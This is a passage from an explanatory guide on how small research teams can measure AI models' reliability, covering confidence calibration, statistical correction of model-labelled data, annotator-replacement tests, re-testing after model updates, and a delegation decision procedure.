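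Their ability to rank tasks varied more. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who started at the top of its list would have saved a lot of effort. But the evidence is weak, because the model solved only nine conjectures, some with the same argument. The overall rate, 9 of 87, has a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 18.5%.

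On the programming tasks, the estimates were barely better than a coin flip at telling good code from bad. In a random pair of one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the success a higher estimate 58% of the time. It did slightly better, at 62%, when it was given the task without the finished code. The other two models showed the same pattern, although the differences could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the reviewing model raises its estimate when code looks plausible, whether or not the code works.

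Asking a model to look for bugs, rather than to confirm that the code was correct, reduced its overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so a team could get the same effect by rescaling the numbers. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, but again the difference may be due to chance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident and that most ranked tasks better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. More thinking doesn't reliably help. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers to logic questions less accurately after working through the questions than before.

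A newer or more accurate model does not necessarily give better confidence estimates. In the tests for *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but one of Google's newest models did worst. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but poorly calibrated, while Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated but only 41% accurate. Training may improve a model's estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a weak agent learned to give useful early warnings once its training rewarded accurate forecasts.

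For now, a team can ask the model to estimate its chance of success before each task, then use its own log to check how often tasks with similar estimates succeed. In Khaitan's study, three of the eight cases with estimates between 80% and 89% succeeded, as did two of the 42 with estimates between 50% and 59%. Such estimates can help a team decide what to delegate or check first. The team still needs to audit a random sample, because auditing only low-confidence outputs would miss mistakes in the high-confidence ones.

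### Correcting labels in bulk

When a model labels 50,000 documents, the researcher usually cares more about the totals than about any single label. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct a total using a small sample that people have also labelled. The method builds on an older technique from survey sampling.

Suppose the model labels 32% of all the documents as complaints. On a random sample of 500, it labels 33% as complaints and people label 29%. The model is four points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 32 − 4 = 28%. In general,

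corrected share = model's share overall − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected share plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

where n is the size of the sample and N is the number of other documents. If the model and the people disagree on 40 of the 500 documents, the interval is 28% plus or minus 2.5 points. The human labels alone would give 29% plus or minus 4 points, and it would take nearly 1,300 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision.

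A poor model makes the interval wider. If it disagreed with people on 150 of the 500 documents, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 4.8 points, which is wider than if the team ignored the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less accurate.

The method assumes that the sample is random, the human labels are right, and nobody used the sample to tune the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the documents. That can be too few in a small collection, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels, and 10% of 300 documents is only 30.

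#### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Correcting the overall share doesn't correct comparisons between groups. Suppose 30% of both younger and older customers complain, but younger customers use more sarcasm, which the model mistakes for praise. The model might find complaints from 22% of younger customers and 29% of older ones, and the researcher would report an age difference that doesn't exist. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) warns that even accurate labels can bias a regression when their errors are related to the variables under study. The researcher needs to correct each group separately or use a version of the method designed for regressions.

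In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, usually because the analysis missed a real effect. The error rate approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance. Prompt choice explained very little of the variation, but someone who deliberately tried a few models and wordings could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect.

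Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10% false positives, while mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30–40%. Corrections brought false positives down to the normal level, but the share of real effects that were missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Even so, a team can't tell from a high accuracy score whether the remaining errors affect its comparison.

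#### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

People often disagree about what counts as a complaint, so there is no correct label to compare the model's answer with. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual people. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, with a small allowance for the model because it is cheaper. The model passes if it meets this standard, by a statistical test, for at least half of the people.

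In larger projects, different people usually label different items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore replace one human label per item with the model's and test whether disagreement rises by more than about 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not in every combination. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

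Passing means that the model's labels agree with people's about as well as another person's would. People and the model could still share a bias, and a regression on the labels could still give wrong results.

### When the model changes

These measurements apply to one model with one set of instructions. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of release, and sometimes update them without a clear list of changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which newer Claude models failed some tasks that older ones had handled. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next. The provider may have changed something, but a language model's output also varies from run to run, so a team should run each test several times before blaming an update.

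*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each new version on a fixed set of tasks and on a fresh set. The fixed set allows a direct comparison, and the fresh set guards against prompts that have come to fit the old tasks. The team should compare individual tasks as well as totals. Suppose the old model passes 24 of 40 tasks (60%) and the new one passes 27 (67.5%). The new model may have passed eight tasks that the old one failed and failed five that the old one passed. If both models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time, so the total is no evidence of improvement. The five new failures still matter, particularly if they are all of one type.

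There doesn't seem to be a shortcut for deciding which tasks to re-run after a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares several candidate warning signs, and none worked for every update studied.

### A procedure for a small team

These methods fit together into a routine, although no study has tested the routine as a whole.

1. **Keep a log by task type.** For each task, record the model version, the minutes spent on the brief and the check, the model's stated confidence, the outcome, and any error that comes to light later. Write down the task type and the expected time without AI before seeing the output. The rates apply only to the kinds of task that people chose to delegate.
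2. **Build a private test.** Collect 20 to 40 finished tasks with known answers for each important type, and keep the answers where the agent can't read them. Include past failures and vary the settings, so that an answer tuned to one case fails on another. For larger questions, an unpublished project can serve as a shadow evaluation.
3. **Measure the check.** Audit a random sample of accepted outputs, or plant errors every few months, including when the reviewer is another model.
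4. **Put the results into the formula.** Use the pessimistic end of each range.
5. **Re-test after every change.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists a new model, a new prompt and a major change to the source documents as reasons to run the tests again. Where the provider allows it, the team should fix the model version so that it can choose when to switch.

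Suppose the log records 14 successes in 30 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 30% to 64%. In the first example, delegation was worthwhile at success rates above 25% with a perfect check and above 65% with the imperfect one. The whole interval lies between those two thresholds, so 30 tasks are enough to show that the decision depends on the quality of the check. The team should spend its next few hours testing the check with planted errors. If the check misses one wrong output in five, the team would need 25 successes in 30 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 65%.

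| What the team observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the success rate is above break-even | Delegates this type of task routinely and checks every output |
| Audits also find few missed errors, and a mistake would be cheap | Checks a random sample instead of every output |
| One costly error gets through | Goes back to checking everything of this type, and adds the error to the private test |
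| The model, prompt or tools change | Checks everything until the new test results are in |
| The whole interval is below break-even | Does the task by hand and tries again with the next model |

Withdrawing trust should take less evidence than widening it, because a team that checks only a sample finds problems late. If the team checks one output in five, it will miss about four errors, on average, before it catches the first.

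### Where measurement fails

Errors that are too rare to measure can still waste too much time to ignore. Suppose one output in a thousand contains an undetected error that wastes 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This adds an average of two hours (0.001 × 2,000) to every task, far more than the 38 minutes that delegation saved in the first example. The team would need 2,995 correct outputs to rule out an error rate that high. At five tasks a week, that would take more than eleven years. Even the 299 needed to rule out a rate of 1% would take over a year, and the provider may have retired the model by then.

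A team can do more to limit the damage from such errors than to make them less frequent. It can keep untouched copies of the raw data, have a person approve any step that can't be reversed, and repeat an important analysis independently before building on it. This makes L smaller even if p and m stay unknown.

Tasks that are hard to check pose a more basic problem. An audit needs someone who can recognize an error, a private test needs known answers, and a corrected share needs reliable human labels. Khaitan and colleagues could count successes on open conjectures because Lean checked the proofs. No comparable check exists for whether an experiment was worth running, and a success rate measured on checkable tasks may not carry over to judgments like that.

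The team can still work out how good the check would have to be. Suppose a researcher would need 40 hours to decide whether to scale up a training recipe, briefing and checking an agent takes 10, and a wrong decision wastes the equivalent of 5,000 hours. Even if the agent is right 90% of the time, delegation saves time on average only if the researcher catches about 95% of its wrong recommendations. She may have no way to find out whether she catches that many, or how often she would be wrong if she decided alone.
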